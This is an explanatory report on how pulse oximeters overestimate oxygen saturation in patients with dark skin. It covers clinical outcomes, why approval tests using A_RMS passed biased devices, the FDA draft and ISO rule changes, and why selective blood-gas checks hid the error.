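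The argument assumes that race affects the result only through skin tone. Race is also associated with differences in illness, treatment and hospital attended, which could inflate the gap by race. For example, *Analysis of Discrepancies Between Pulse Oximetry and Arterial Oxygen Saturation Measurements* (Wong, Charpignon and colleagues, 2021) found that clinicians took an arterial sample in 5.6% of White patients' hospital visits and 2.8% of Black patients' visits. The Black patients who had the test may therefore have been sicker than the White patients who had it, which could widen the gap.

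The pooled results don't show which effect is larger. Shi and colleagues estimated that oximeters in the older studies read too high by an average of 1.11 points in people with dark skin and 1.52 points in people described as Black. Dilution alone would produce the opposite pattern, but the two figures come from different studies and their margins of error overlap.

Recording skin tone by eye is only a partial remedy. The 2024 review reports that the Fitzpatrick scale doesn't give valid results in 40 to 60% of people. Room lighting changes how both skin and color charts look, and assessors of different backgrounds may judge the same skin differently. Instruments avoid most of these problems, but old records lack instrument measurements if none were taken at the time.

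Race also poorly predicts whether an oximeter will miss low oxygen in an individual patient. Parr and colleagues found occult hypoxemia 1.39 times as common in a combined group of Asian, Latino, Indigenous, multiracial and other patients as in White patients. That group is so mixed that the figure is of little use for judging the risk to any one person in it. Only three of the 18 record-based studies in the 2024 review reported which make of oximeter the hospital had used, so these studies can't show whether some devices caused most of the missed cases.

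### Organ failure and death

Wong and colleagues studied what happened to patients after a false reading. They combined five American databases, mostly from intensive care, and took the first suitable pair of measurements from each of 87,971 hospital visits. They defined hidden hypoxemia as an SaO2 below 88% with an oximeter reading of 88% or more. It occurred in 6.9% of Black patients and 4.9% of White patients.

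The gap is smaller than in 2020 partly because the definition is looser. A reading of 88% with a true value of 87% counts as a miss, and errors that small are common in everyone. The study also reported risk by oximeter reading, which is closer to how a nurse would use the display. The risk of hidden hypoxemia was 5% at a reading of 94% among White patients and still 5% at a reading of 97% among Black patients.

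Patients with hidden hypoxemia had more organ failure a day after the blood draw, as measured by the SOFA score, which adds up the degree of failure in six organ systems and runs from 0 to 24. At the time of the draw, White patients with and without hidden hypoxemia had nearly the same average score (5.3 and 5.2), but a day later the averages were 7.2 and 6.3. The gap was similar among Black patients a day later (8.2 and 7.3). These scores were missing for just over half of the patients because two of the five databases didn't have them.

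Patients with hidden hypoxemia also died in hospital more often. About 21% of Black patients with hidden hypoxemia died, compared with 15% of other Black patients. Among White patients, the figures were 26% and 15%. The association remained after the researchers adjusted for age, sex and SOFA score.

The study compared patients whose low oxygen the oximeter missed with a group in which nearly everyone had adequate oxygen. Low oxygen is dangerous whether or not anyone notices it, so the figures don't show that oximeter errors caused deaths. To measure the harm of missing low oxygen, researchers would need to compare missed cases with detected ones.

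Before the blood test, patients with hidden hypoxemia already had more lactate in their blood than patients without it (3.15 against 2.66 milligrams per decilitre, in the paper's units), a common sign that tissues are short of oxygen. They also had higher creatinine, which rises when the kidneys fail. Adjusting for a severity score may not remove these differences.

Parr and colleagues reviewed this study and three others on the outcomes of occult hypoxemia. They judged the evidence insufficient to draw firm conclusions about whether harm differed by race. Patients with occult hypoxemia did worse in most of the studies, but the studies differed in how they defined both the error and the outcome.

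### Delayed treatment for covid-19

The covid-19 pandemic allowed a better comparison because hospitals tied specific drugs to an oxygen threshold. *Clinical Outcomes Associated With Overestimation of Oxygen Saturation by Pulse Oximetry* (Fawzy, Wu and colleagues, 2023) used records from 186 American hospitals owned by one company. Patients met the criteria for remdesivir, an antiviral drug, and dexamethasone, a steroid, when their saturation fell below 94%.

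The researchers studied 8,635 patients who arrived with an oximeter reading of 94% or more, were not receiving extra oxygen, and later had a paired blood test. They called a patient's need for treatment unrecognized if the first blood test showed an SaO2 below 94% while the oximeter still read 94% or more, and recognized if both values were below 94%. Both groups qualified for treatment, so the main difference between them was whether the oximeter had shown the need.

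Black patients had 46% higher odds than White patients of having a need for treatment go unrecognized, and Hispanic patients had 18% higher odds. Patients whose need the oximeter missed had a modest delay, waiting a median of 7.3 hours for treatment, compared with 6.5 hours for the others. The adjusted hazard ratio was 0.90, which means that at any given moment an untreated patient in the missed group was about 10% less likely to start treatment than one in the other group.

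The missed group also had 2.41 times the odds of returning to hospital within 30 days (95% confidence interval 1.39 to 4.18). That is surprisingly large given that the median wait differed by less than an hour. Readmission was rare, and the percentages in the paper imply fewer than a hundred cases. Patients in the missed group also had slightly shorter stays and fewer deaths, though neither difference was statistically significant. Perhaps some of them were less ill, went home sooner and so had more time in which to be readmitted. The researchers adjusted for severity of illness, but records are an imperfect measure of it.

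Fawzy and colleagues found no good evidence that a missed need delayed treatment more, or raised readmissions more, in one racial group than in another. Black patients still bore more of the delay because the oximeter missed their need more often. The estimated effect on treatment was also somewhat stronger in Black and Hispanic patients than in White patients, and the study may have been too small to confirm a difference of that size.

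This analysis includes only patients who eventually had the blood test that exposed the oximeter's error. Patients with a falsely reassuring reading who never had blood drawn could have waited much longer, and Fawzy and colleagues suspect that their outcomes were worse.

### Did the error change decisions about ventilation?

In *Path-specific effects for pulse-oximetry guided decisions in critical care*, Zhang, Jung and colleagues (2025) tried to separate cause from association more formally. They studied invasive ventilation, in which a machine pushes air into the lungs through a tube in the windpipe. Their data covered 37,222 intensive-care admissions from the eICU database of hospitals across the United States and 4,897 from the MIMIC-IV database of one Boston hospital.

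Black and White patients may receive different amounts of ventilation for many reasons, including their health before admission, the severity of their current illness and the prejudices of staff. Zhang and colleagues wanted only the part that passes through oxygen measurements. They therefore asked what would happen to Black patients if their oxygen measurements followed the pattern seen in comparable White patients and everything else stayed the same. Nobody can observe that outcome, but under certain assumptions it equals

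Σ E[Y | Black, w, v, z] · P(v | White, w, z) · P(w | Black, z) · P(z)

Y is the outcome, such as whether the patient received ventilation. z stands for age, sex and illness before admission, w for laboratory results and vital signs in intensive care, and v for the oxygen measurements. The sum runs over all combinations of z, w and v. Only the second factor uses White patients' data, which replace Black patients' oxygen measurements and leave everything else unchanged. Subtracting this sum from the expected outcome for Black patients gives the effect that passes through oxygen measurements.

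Oximeter error had a tiny effect on whether patients received ventilation, lowering the rate for Black patients by 0.21 percentage points in eICU and 0.46 points in MIMIC-IV. It had a larger effect on duration, adding 2.3 hours of ventilation in eICU and 7.4 hours in MIMIC-IV. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a misleading oximeter rarely changes the decision to start ventilation because clinicians also use other information. They don't have a settled explanation for the longer duration.

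The analysis usefully corrects the assumption that every oximeter error changes treatment. But it is less decisive about the oximeter than its design suggests, because v includes the true SaO2 as well as the reading and the difference between them. Any true difference in oxygen levels between Black and White patients that remained after the adjustments would therefore count as part of the effect.

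The method also fails if something unrecorded influences both w and v. The state of the patient's lungs is an obvious candidate, since it affects both breathing rate and oxygen saturation. The narrow margins of error in the paper don't include this uncertainty.

The choice of outcome also matters, because putting someone on a ventilator is a major step that doctors take after looking at the whole patient. Every patient in the analysis also had at least one arterial blood measurement, so clinicians often had a more accurate reading than the oximeter's. Other information is less likely to correct the oximeter's error when decisions follow a threshold more mechanically, such as eligibility for a covid-19 drug or for oxygen at home.

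### Sleep apnea

Sleep clinics judge the severity of sleep apnea by counting how often breathing stops or becomes shallow during the night. Under a common rule, they count an event only if the oximeter reading drops by at least four percentage points.

Healthcare in Europe's *Pulse oximetry may miss sleep apnea in Black patients* (2026) describes a study by Ali Azarbarzin and other researchers at Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Boston. They checked how many breathing events identified from airflow measurements also met the four-point rule. The proportion was 21% lower in Black than in White participants in one large cohort and 20% lower in another.

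For this to happen, the oximeter's error has to grow as oxygen falls, as expected from the optics. If the oximeter reads half a point high at 96% and one and a half points high at 92%, it shows the four-point drop as only three points, and the event doesn't count. An oximeter that always read two points high would still show the full drop, from 98 to 94%.

The study didn't test this explanation against arterial blood, so Black participants' oxygen may truly have fallen less during each event. Two findings make it less likely that this accounts for the entire racial difference in the oxygen-based scores. When the researchers scored severity by the heart's response to each event, they found no comparable racial difference. The heart-rate score was also associated with later heart disease or death among Black participants in both cohorts, while the oxygen-based scores were not significantly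 associated with either. But heart rate is also only an indirect sign of how serious an event was, so the study provides stronger evidence that the two proxies disagree than it does about which one is right.

### Prediction models that use the readings

Hospital software takes in oximeter readings too, and may use them to predict which patients will deteriorate or die. In *Evaluating the Impact of Pulse Oximetry Bias in Machine Learning*, Martins, Matos and colleagues (2024) examined whether the oximeter's error carries over into such predictions. According to ICCN (2026), a newsletter for critical-care staff, the researchers used BOLD, a collection of 163,396 nearly simultaneous pairs of oximeter readings (SpO2) and blood measurements (SaO2) linked to patients' records. They trained two models with the same patients, features and settings, but gave one the oximeter reading and the other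 the blood measurement.

Among patients whose oximeter read at least three points too high, the model's recall for deaths (the share of deaths it flagged) was 0.63 with the blood measurement and 0.59 with the oximeter reading. The model therefore missed about four more of every 100 deaths in this group when it used the oximeter reading.

The choice of measurement fairly clearly caused the loss, since nothing else differed between the models. The model trained on oximeter readings didn't learn to correct them, and doing so would be hard. Two patients can both have a reading of 93% when one has a true saturation of 93% and the other 87%, and the model has to treat them alike unless another input distinguishes them.

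The size of the effect is less certain. The estimate comes from one dataset, and both models missed more than a third of the deaths even with the better measurement, so oximeter error was far from their biggest problem. The result also compares two measurements in patients with large overestimates, not Black patients with White patients. A racial gap would follow to the extent that large overestimates are more common in Black patients, as the hospital records indicate they are. ICCN adds that nobody has measured the effect on software in use at a hospital.

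ICCN also argues that the usual audits of medical software would miss the error, because the same oximeter helps produce both the model's inputs and the outcomes used to judge it. Whether that is right depends on the outcome. A model that predicts the severity of sleep apnea could look accurate for Black patients by reproducing the oximeter's undercount of oxygen drops. But hospitals record deaths without using an oximeter, so an auditor who compared the recall of a model that predicts death across skin tones could find a gap, provided that someone had recorded the patients' skin tone.

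## Why approval tests passed devices that missed more cases in dark skin

Before selling a pulse oximeter for medical use, a company normally compares the device's readings with oxygen levels measured in arterial blood. These tests could have shown decades ago that oximeters read higher in dark skin, since they use the right reference measurement and the testers can see each volunteer's skin. But a typical test included only about two people with dark skin, and the device passed or failed on a single figure that combined everyone's errors. That figure barely changes when readings rise by one percentage point, even though the number of missed cases of low oxygen can rise by more than half.

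### Ten volunteers and one score

As in calibration, healthy volunteers breathe low-oxygen air during the approval test, but this time researchers check the finished device's readings against SaO2. Under the FDA's 2013 guidance, about ten volunteers and 200 pairs of measurements were enough. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) standard, which British regulators expect companies to meet, also required only ten people.

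This section uses "approval" loosely, because most oximeters reach the American market through clearance, in which a company shows the FDA that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale.

The main result of the test is the accuracy root mean square, or A_RMS. It combines the mean error with the standard deviation (SD), which describes how widely the individual errors scatter around that mean:

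A_RMS = √(mean error² + SD²)

A pulse oximeter's A_RMS is the square root of the average squared error, and the usual limit is 3 percentage points. If the errors follow a bell curve centered on zero, an A_RMS of 3 means that about two-thirds of readings fall within 3 points of the true saturation and about one in 40 is more than 6 points too high. A device that passes can therefore still be badly wrong occasionally, whatever the patient's skin color.

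According to Parr and colleagues, the FDA's 2013 advice recommended including two darkly pigmented people or 15% of the sample, whichever was larger. The Lancet Global Health commission on medical oxygen objects in *Reducing global inequities in medical oxygen access* that the FDA never defined dark skin, so each company could decide for itself who qualified. Accounts of the ISO standard differ. Martin and colleagues write that the 2017 edition had no requirements on skin tone, while Pologe and colleagues describe a minimum of two darkly pigmented people in ten.

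A test that combines all volunteers' errors can pass a device that is much less accurate for two volunteers in ten. In a hypothetical example, the mean error is zero for eight light-skinned volunteers and 4 points for two dark-skinned volunteers, with an SD of 2 in both groups. The A_RMS is 2.0 for the light-skinned volunteers and 4.5 for the dark-skinned ones, but 2.7 for all ten together, so the device passes.

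A company that compared the two groups would have learned little from so few people. Suppose that each volunteer's average error varies around the group's average with an SD of 1.5 points. With two dark-skinned and eight light-skinned volunteers, the margin of error on the gap between the groups is about 2.3 points, so a true gap of 1.5 points would be hard to distinguish from no gap. Collecting more readings from the same ten people wouldn't help much, because the uncertainty comes mainly from differences between people. Parr and colleagues note that the FDA has acknowledged that it did not recommend designing these studies to detect differences between demographic groups.

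Oximeters also pass more easily when tested on healthy volunteers than on hospital patients. *Accuracy and Bias of Pulse Oximetry in the Intensive Care Unit* reports that two of the three oximeters tested prospectively on critically ill patients did not meet the FDA's 2013 criteria. The study found no clear effect of skin tone, though it could not rule out a small one. The main problem it found was random error, which was large enough to hide subtler differences between groups.

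### How a one-point shift changes the number of missed cases

A doctor who sees a reading of 94% needs to know how likely it is that the true saturation is below 88%. That happens only if the oximeter reads more than 6 points too high. Benner and colleagues estimate the chance by assuming that the errors follow a bell curve:

p = 1 − Φ((SpO2 − 88 − mean error) / SD)

Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value. For Black patients, Benner and colleagues used the mean error of 1.16 and SD of 4.48 that Parr and colleagues had pooled from hospital studies. This gives (94 − 88 − 1.16) / 4.48 = 1.08, and 14% of the curve lies above 1.08. For White patients, with a mean error of 0.44 and an SD of 3.80, the result is 1.46, and 7% lies above it. At the same reading, Black patients are therefore about twice as likely to have undetected low oxygen.

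To show what A_RMS adds, the middle row of this table uses the figures for White patients but raises the mean error by one point and changes nothing else.

| | Mean error | SD | A_RMS | Readings of 94% that hide SaO2 below 88% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White patients, pooled | 0.44 | 3.80 | 3.83 | 7.2% |
| Same SD, one point higher | 1.44 | 3.80 | 4.06 | 11.5% |
| Black patients, pooled | 1.16 | 4.48 | 4.63 | 14.0% |

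A_RMS rises by about 6%, while the share of hidden cases rises by about 60%. A_RMS changes little because it squares the mean error and the SD before adding them. An SD of 3.80 contributes 14.4, and a mean error of 1.44 adds only 2.1. The share of hidden cases grows much more because every reading is one point higher, which lifts more low-oxygen patients above the treatment threshold. These patients are in the tail of a bell curve, which thins out quickly, so even a small shift adds many more cases.

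Squaring also makes errors count the same whether the device reads too high or too low. With an SD of 2.2, an oximeter that reads 2 points high on average and one that reads 2 points low both have an A_RMS of 2.97 and pass. By the same formula, when the device reads 94%, the patient's oxygen is actually low about 3.5% of the time with the first device and about once in 7,000 readings with the second. The second device would give many more false alarms, which have their own drawbacks, but a false alarm at least leads someone to check the patient.

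The table's comparison of Black and White patients is weaker evidence against A_RMS than the one-point shift. A_RMS differs by 21% between the two groups, mostly because the errors in Black patients are more widely spread. If only the mean error had differed, the hidden share for Black patients would have been about 10%, so the wider spread accounts for more than half of the increase from 7% to 14%. A_RMS reflects spread, but it shows this difference only if someone calculates it separately for each group.

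*Impact of Skin Pigmentation on Pulse Oximetry Blood Oxygenation*, a meta-analysis, found a modest difference in accuracy between skin tones. With one outlying study excluded, the pooled A_RMS was 3.00 for light skin, 2.91 for medium skin and 3.40 for dark skin. A reader could easily take the difference between 3.00 and 3.40 to be minor, because A_RMS doesn't show how many patients have readings on the wrong side of a treatment threshold.

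The bell-curve formula is simplified because it applies the same errors at every saturation, although oximeters tend to read high when oxygen is low. It also leaves out how common low oxygen is among the patients, so the 14% and 7% are not predictions for any particular ward. As a check, Benner and colleagues averaged the formula over typical hospital patients' readings and got a risk 2.1 times as high in Black patients, between the two ratios that Parr and colleagues had pooled. In the model, the ratio rises with the reading, from about 1.5 at 92% to 6.6 at 100%, although hidden cases are rare at the highest readings.

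### EXAKT

The formula suggests that A_RMS could stay nearly level while missed cases multiply. EXAKT, the English study of home oximeters, tested this in patients.

Martin and colleagues recruited their 903 patients in 24 intensive care units between June 2022 and August 2024. All were on ventilators and already had a catheter in an artery. Just before a routine blood sample, staff put two of the five study oximeters on fingers of the same hand, waited for the readings to settle, wrote them down and drew the blood immediately. This avoided the gap of up to ten minutes between reading and blood sample that weakens studies of old records. Staff used a separate hospital oximeter for the patients' care, so the study readings couldn't influence treatment. The 5,656 blood samples gave 11,018 pairs of oximeter and blood measurements.

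The researchers measured skin tone on the back of the hand with a spectrophotometer, taking four measurements per patient. From these they calculated the individual typology angle (ITA):

ITA = arctan((L* − 50) / b*) × 180/π

The individual typology angle (ITA) is calculated from L*, which runs from black at 0 to white at 100, and b*, which measures how yellow or blue the skin is. A higher ITA means lighter skin. The typical patient had an ITA of 46° in the lightest group and −44° in the darkest. Because ITA is continuous, the statistical models could use each patient's value instead of a few categories.

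The shift of 0.6 to 1.5 points between typical light and dark skin produced a much larger difference in missed cases. Martin and colleagues counted a miss when SaO2 was 92% or below but the oximeter read above 94%, the English home scheme's threshold for seeking medical help. Depending on the device, oximeters missed 1.2 to 26.9% of such cases in light skin and 7.6 to 62.2% in dark skin. The miss rate was 5.3 to 35.3 percentage points higher in dark skin, and 2.3 to 7.1 times the rate in light skin. False positives fell as skin got darker.

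A shift of at most 1.5 points could add 35 points to a false-negative rate because many readings fell close to the 95% cutoff. Of the 891 samples with an SaO2 of 92% or less, 796 were between 88 and 92%. Suppose that an oximeter's readings for patients with a true saturation of 91% average 93.5%, with an SD of 1.6 points. About 27% of them will round to 95% or more and count as misses. If the average rises by 1.5 points to 95%, about 62% will. These invented figures nearly reproduce the results for the worst of the five devices.

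A_RMS showed no clear or consistent pattern across skin tones. Martin and colleagues give two reasons. Random error dominates the figure, as in the table above, and the five oximeters read low at high saturations, where the extra points from dark skin bring the reading closer to the truth. In another invented example, an oximeter used on light skin reads one point low when oxygen is plentiful and one point high when it is scarce, with an SD of 2. In dark skin it reads one point higher throughout, so its mean error is zero when oxygen is plentiful and two points when it is scarce. If three-quarters of the readings come from patients with plenty of oxygen, A_RMS is 2.24 for both groups, because the smaller error when oxygen is plentiful, where accuracy matters least, offsets the larger error when it is scarce, where accuracy matters most.

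Martin and colleagues therefore reject the simple view that oximeters work worse in dark skin. But the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve tended to fall as skin got darker, so a fixed correction would not fully repair these devices.

The choice of device mattered even more than skin tone. The best device missed 7.6% of cases in dark skin, while the worst missed 26.9% in light skin. English patients had no way of knowing whether they had received one of the better or worse devices.

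EXAKT tested five cheap home-use oximeters on critically ill patients, many of whom probably had weak blood flow to the fingers. Weak flow seems to worsen the effect of dark skin, so the gap may be smaller among people at home. Only 95 of the blood samples had an SaO2 below 88%, too few for a precise estimate of occult hypoxemia. The results also don't transfer directly to hospital oximeters, although Martin and colleagues cite a pilot study of only 12 patients in which an FDA-cleared intensive-care model read considerably too high in those with dark skin.

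Martin and colleagues also cite a laboratory test that supports the finding about A_RMS. Of 11 fingertip oximeters tested on healthy volunteers, nine performed worse in people with the darkest skin, but only five had an A_RMS above 3. At least four of the nine would therefore have met the usual limit.

### The error was in the literature by 1990

Researchers first reported the problem in the 1980s, soon after hospitals began to use the device. *A review of the effect of skin pigmentation on pulse oximeter accuracy* (Al-Halawani, Charlton and colleagues, 2023) lists several dozen publications on differences in accuracy between skin tones.

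In 1990, Jubran and Tobin published a study of 54 intensive-care patients on ventilators, testing what oximeter reading doctors should aim for when adjusting a patient's oxygen supply. A target of 92% was reliable in White patients, but Black patients needed a target of 95%. In Black patients, 27% of readings were wrong by more than 4 percentage points, compared with 11% in White patients. The study was small, but it reported the main result of the 2020 comparison thirty years earlier, and doctors could have used its targets at the bedside.

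Laboratory studies later ruled out some other explanations, such as differences in illness. In *Effects of skin pigmentation on pulse oximeter accuracy at low saturation* (2005), Bickler, Feiner and Severinghaus tested Nellcor, Novametrix and Nonin oximeters on 11 volunteers with dark skin and 10 with light skin, holding each person's saturation steady at levels between 60 and 100%. The oximeters overestimated saturation more in dark skin, and the error grew as saturation fell. *Dark skin decreases the accuracy of pulse oximeters at low oxygen saturation* (2007), from the same laboratory, tested Masimo, Nellcor and Nonin devices, with both clip-on and adhesive sensors, on 36 volunteers with a range of skin tones. It again found lower accuracy in dark skin at low saturation.

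It is largely fair to say that the error was published and ignored before 2020, and that calling it "undetected" lets device makers, regulators and doctors off too lightly. The FDA's 2013 advice to include people with dark skin shows that the regulator knew skin color might matter, and it cites the 2005 study among its evidence in its later draft rules.

Still, the literature did not show how many patients were at risk. APSF, an American foundation for patient safety in anesthesia, dates the evidence to at least 2005 but notes that the laboratory studies had not found a bias as large as the one in the 2020 hospital records. The laboratory errors were also greatest below 80% saturation, where most patients have an abnormal reading on any device. A doctor who read these papers could reasonably have concluded that the problem was confined to extreme cases. An average error of one or two points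 near 90% also looked harmless because the official tolerance was three points.

The error was therefore "undetected" only in hospital practice, because specialists had described it in the research literature. A nurse could not tell from a reading of 94% that it deserved less trust in one patient than in another. The oximeter is thus a precedent for errors that persist in use after specialists have described them, rather than for errors that nobody has found.

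Hospitals that wanted to choose a better oximeter had little information to help them. The FDA publishes a summary for each device it clears, and a research letter in JAMA Network Open found that only 25% of the summaries since 2016 mention race, ethnicity or skin color. *FDA releases guidance to improve pulse oximeter accuracy*, a notice from AONL, an American association of nurse leaders, quotes the letter's description of "low but improving uptake". Companies may have tested the other devices on people with dark skin, but those summaries don't report accuracy by skin tone, and even a summary that mentions skin color may not.

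### What the FDA proposed in 2025

The FDA warned the public in February 2021 that skin pigmentation, among other things, could affect oximeter readings. Its outside advisers met in November 2022 and concluded that prescription oximeters performed differently in dark and light skin, which put patients at greater risk. They met again in February 2024. In January 2025 the agency published draft rules titled *Pulse Oximeters for Medical Purposes*. The table compares them with the 2013 advice.

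| | 2013 advice | January 2025 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Volunteers | About 10 | 150 or more |
| Pairs of measurements | About 200 | 3,000 or more |
| Skin tone | Two people with dark skin or 15%, with "dark" undefined | At least 25% in each of three groups on a ten-shade scale, plus ITA |
| Gap in mean error between skin tones | No limit | Below 1.5 points at saturations above 85%, and below 3.5 points from 70 to 85% |

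The ten-shade scale is the Monk Skin Tone scale, and testers judge by eye which shade matches the forehead. The FDA's three groups are shades 1 to 4, 5 to 7 and 8 to 10. At least half of the darkest group should have an ITA of −50° or lower, so a company can't fill that group with people who only just qualify. Testers should also measure ITA where the sensor touches the skin. A device has to stay within the limits in two comparisons, one between the three groups and one across a 100-degree difference in ITA at the sensor.

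Other recommendations make it harder to get a flattering result. Companies should not test a device on the volunteers they used to calibrate it. They should keep every enrolled volunteer and every pair of measurements in the analysis, including incomplete ones, and report how many are incomplete. The whole 95% confidence interval for the gap, not just the measured gap, has to be below 1.5 points.

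Having at least 38 people in the lightest and darkest groups shrinks the margin of error on the gap from about 2.3 points to about 0.7, under the same assumption as before about differences between people. This is the most important change, because a company that follows the draft would detect a gap as large as the one EXAKT found in its worst device.

The draft keeps A_RMS, with a limit of 3, although the advisers had proposed a lower one in 2022. That matters less than it would have before, because the draft now sets a separate limit on the gap, which A_RMS couldn't limit. But a lower A_RMS would help patients of every skin color, because much of the risk of a large overestimate comes from random error.

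### Two criticisms of the draft

Martin and colleagues think the limit of 1.5 points is too generous. It is at the upper end of the gaps that EXAKT found, and those gaps were associated with large differences in missed cases. The threshold arithmetic supports their view. If the SD is 3.80 and the mean error rises by 1.5 points, from 0.44 to 1.94, the share of readings of 94% that hide low oxygen doubles from about 7% to 14%. With a more precise device, the share is smaller but grows by a larger factor. If the SD is 2, raising the mean error from 0 to 1.5 points increases the share from 0.1% to 1.2%.

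The confidence-interval rule makes the limit stricter than it sounds. A device with a true gap of 1.5 points would pass only about one time in 40. With a margin of error of 0.7, the measured gap would have to be about 0.8 or less to pass. EXAKT's light and dark patients were 90 degrees apart in ITA, so its gaps correspond to roughly 0.7 to 1.7 points over the 100 degrees in the draft. The worst of the five devices would almost certainly fail, and some of the others probably would too. The criticism still holds for the devices that pass, because a true gap of even one point raises the hidden share by about 60% when the SD is 3.80. A limit on the false-negative rate at the thresholds doctors use would address the harm more directly, but testing it would require many more readings near those thresholds.

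Lipnick, Ehie, Igaga and colleagues make the other criticism in a JAMA journal. According to Medical Brief's *Shortcomings of new FDA pulse oximetry guidelines*, they call the draft a great step forward but warn that it may have several unintended negative consequences unless the FDA refines it. Lipnick also worked on the San Francisco study of weak blood flow.

A study of 150 volunteers with arterial catheters costs far more than a study of ten, and small manufacturers of cheap oximeters may be unable to pay for it. Poorer hospitals could then have fewer devices to choose from, and a patient with no oximeter is worse off than one whose oximeter reads a point too high. Al-Faruque (2025), in *Stakeholders*, reports that organisations commenting on the draft asked the FDA to justify the larger sample and to bring its rules closer to the new ISO standard. Pologe and colleagues describe the 2025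 draft of that standard as requiring only 24 volunteers, with at least six from the darkest three shades and six from the lightest. On the same assumption as before, comparing six people with six would give a margin of error of about 1.7 points, which is a good statistical reason to require more volunteers, even if some companies can't afford to test 150.

The FDA draft also has a gap that neither criticism covers. Gudelunas and colleagues found that oximeters missed low oxygen most often when dark skin and weak blood flow occurred together. For weak flow, the FDA suggests testing the device on an electronic simulator, which has no skin. ISO's committee warns in the final draft of *Medical electrical equipment* that such testers can't confirm whether a device's calibration is accurate. Companies would have to report how strong the volunteers' pulses were, but a device could pass every test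 without being tried on anyone with both dark skin and weak blood flow.

MedTech Dive reports that the FDA's draft guidance leaves out oximeters sold for general wellness, which include many of those in pharmacies and online shops. The FDA asks makers of oximeters it has already cleared only to test whether they perform differently across skin tones and send in the results, and it plans to list the devices that do well. Since FDA guidance isn't binding, older models can stay in use.

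### Which rules are final in December 2026

ISO published the third edition of *Medical electrical equipment* in April 2026, replacing the 2017 edition. The new standard requires more volunteers with a wider range of skin tones, lowers the highest permitted A_RMS and makes companies disclose more about their tests. Companies must also determine differential bias, which measures how much each person's mean error depends on a factor such as skin pigmentation. This requirement at least partly addresses Martin and colleagues' criticism in January that the standard relied on A_RMS alone. In Britain, however, compliance is expected but not compulsory.

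The FDA guidance is still a draft. The agency had planned to publish it in fiscal 2024 but missed that date. On October 1, 2026, it released its priorities for fiscal 2027, which ends in September. Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that finalizing the oximeter guidance is on a second-tier list of documents that the agency will publish if it has the resources. The draft also needs revision because it relies on the test method in the 2017 ISO standard, which ISO has since replaced. Until the FDA finishes the guidance, its 2013 advice to test on ten volunteers, two of them with dark skin, remains in place.

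## Why routine blood-gas checks did not expose the error

Hospitals could have found the error without a special study. When a clinician draws arterial blood soon after an oximeter reading, the blood-gas result can also be used to check the oximeter, and hospitals have been producing these paired measurements since the 1980s. But clinicians drew blood from few patients, and a falsely normal oximeter reading gave them no reason to order a blood test. The pairs they did collect were noisy, and hardly anyone sorted them by race or skin color.

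### One check for every 2,250 reassuring readings

Valbuena and colleagues show most clearly how rare these checks were. They used records from 2013 to 2019 from the Veterans Health Administration, which runs more than 100 hospitals for US veterans. Outside intensive care, staff recorded 54,048,788 oximeter readings of 92% or more in Black and White patients. Only 24,009 of those readings, about one in 2,250, had a usable blood measurement within ten minutes.

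Staff drew blood somewhat more often than this suggests, because the researchers left out calculated SaO2 values and samples with no oximeter reading close in time. Patients also have many oximeter readings during a stay, so more than one in 2,250 patients had a blood gas. The hospitals obtained 1.7 SaO2 results per 1,000 days of oximeter monitoring in White patients and 1.5 in Black patients, a small difference that is unlikely to be due to chance (odds ratio 0.89, 95% confidence interval 0.86 to 0.91). At these rates, a hospital with 200 monitored ward patients would get one result about every three days.

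The blood tests also went mostly to very sick people. Nearly half of the 70,153 pairs in the veterans' records came from days in intensive care, and the researchers excluded those pairs to study ordinary wards. The remaining ward patients were not typical either. White patients had chronic lung disease on 57% of the days with a pair and Black patients on 43%, and about one patient in ten died within 30 days of admission.

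Blood-gas checks on children are even more concentrated among the sickest. Andrist, Nuppnau and colleagues (2022), in *Association of Race With Pulse Oximetry Accuracy in Hospitalized Children*, studied 1,120 stays at a Michigan hospital in which a child had both a pulse oximeter reading and a blood-gas test. Only 43 of those children needed no extra oxygen or other help with breathing. Occult hypoxemia accompanied 9.6% of reassuring oximeter readings in Black children and 5.8% in White children, but the study provides little evidence about children on ordinary wards, who seldom have blood-gas tests.

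In the veterans' hospitals, SaO2 was below 88% for 19.6% of the reassuring readings in Black patients and 15.6% of those in White patients. The gap was 4.0 percentage points after the researchers adjusted for age, sex, illness and extra oxygen (95% confidence interval 2.7 to 5.3). The rate for Hispanic patients was 16.2%. After adjustment, it was 2.5 points above the White rate, though the confidence interval for that difference almost reached zero.

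Black and White patients with paired measurements had almost the same median SaO2 (94.3% and 94.0%), but the median oximeter reading was 97% in Black patients and 95% in White patients. A nurse comparing the displays would have thought the Black patients were doing better.

### A normal reading gives no reason to check

Clinicians order a blood gas when something worries them, such as a low oximeter reading. If the oximeter shows 94% when the true saturation is 86%, the reading gives them no reason to order the test. They may still order it because the patient is breathless or confused, but otherwise the error goes unnoticed.

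This problem, called selective verification, affects many medical tests. *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* (de Groot, Bossuyt and colleagues, 2011) gives the example of scans for the spread of cancer. A surgeon can sample a spot that shows up on the scan, but after a clear scan there is no obvious place to sample. The samples therefore reveal the scan's false alarms but almost none of its misses.

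A hypothetical example shows how much error can go unnoticed when clinicians mostly check low readings. Two groups each contain 1,000 patients whose oxygen is truly low. The oximeter reads low for 900 patients in Group A but only 750 in Group B. Clinicians draw blood after 30% of low readings and 1% of normal readings in both groups.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Low readings | 900 | 750 |
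| Normal readings (misses) | 100 | 250 |
| Blood tests after a low reading | 270 | 225 |
| Blood tests after a normal reading, on average | 1 | 2.5 |
| Apparent miss rate, from blood tests alone | 0.4% | 1.1% |
| True miss rate | 10% | 25% |

A hospital that judged the oximeter by its blood tests would conclude that the device catches about 99% of low-oxygen cases in both groups, and would see a gap of 0.7 percentage points instead of the true 15.

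Selective testing distorts the ratio between the groups' miss rates less than it distorts the rates themselves. A low reading is 30 times as likely as a normal one to lead to a blood test, so the odds of a miss appear 30 times too low in both groups, and Group B still seems to have about three times Group A's miss rate. But the hospital would be comparing one detected miss in Group A with two or three in Group B. About three times in ten, chance alone would leave Group B with no more detected misses than Group A. With ten times as many patients, the counts would be about 10 and 25, and chance would be a much less likely explanation for the difference.

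Selective verification causes less bias in the other measure of misses, the share of reassuring readings that are wrong. If clinicians chose at random which normal readings to check, even a small sample would give a fair estimate of this share. de Groot and colleagues confirm that when the decision to check depends only on the test result, selective checking distorts sensitivity and specificity but not the predictive values. This is a good argument for reporting the share of reassuring readings that are wrong, as most hospital studies do, but a hospital can't get the false-negative rate directly from selective checks.

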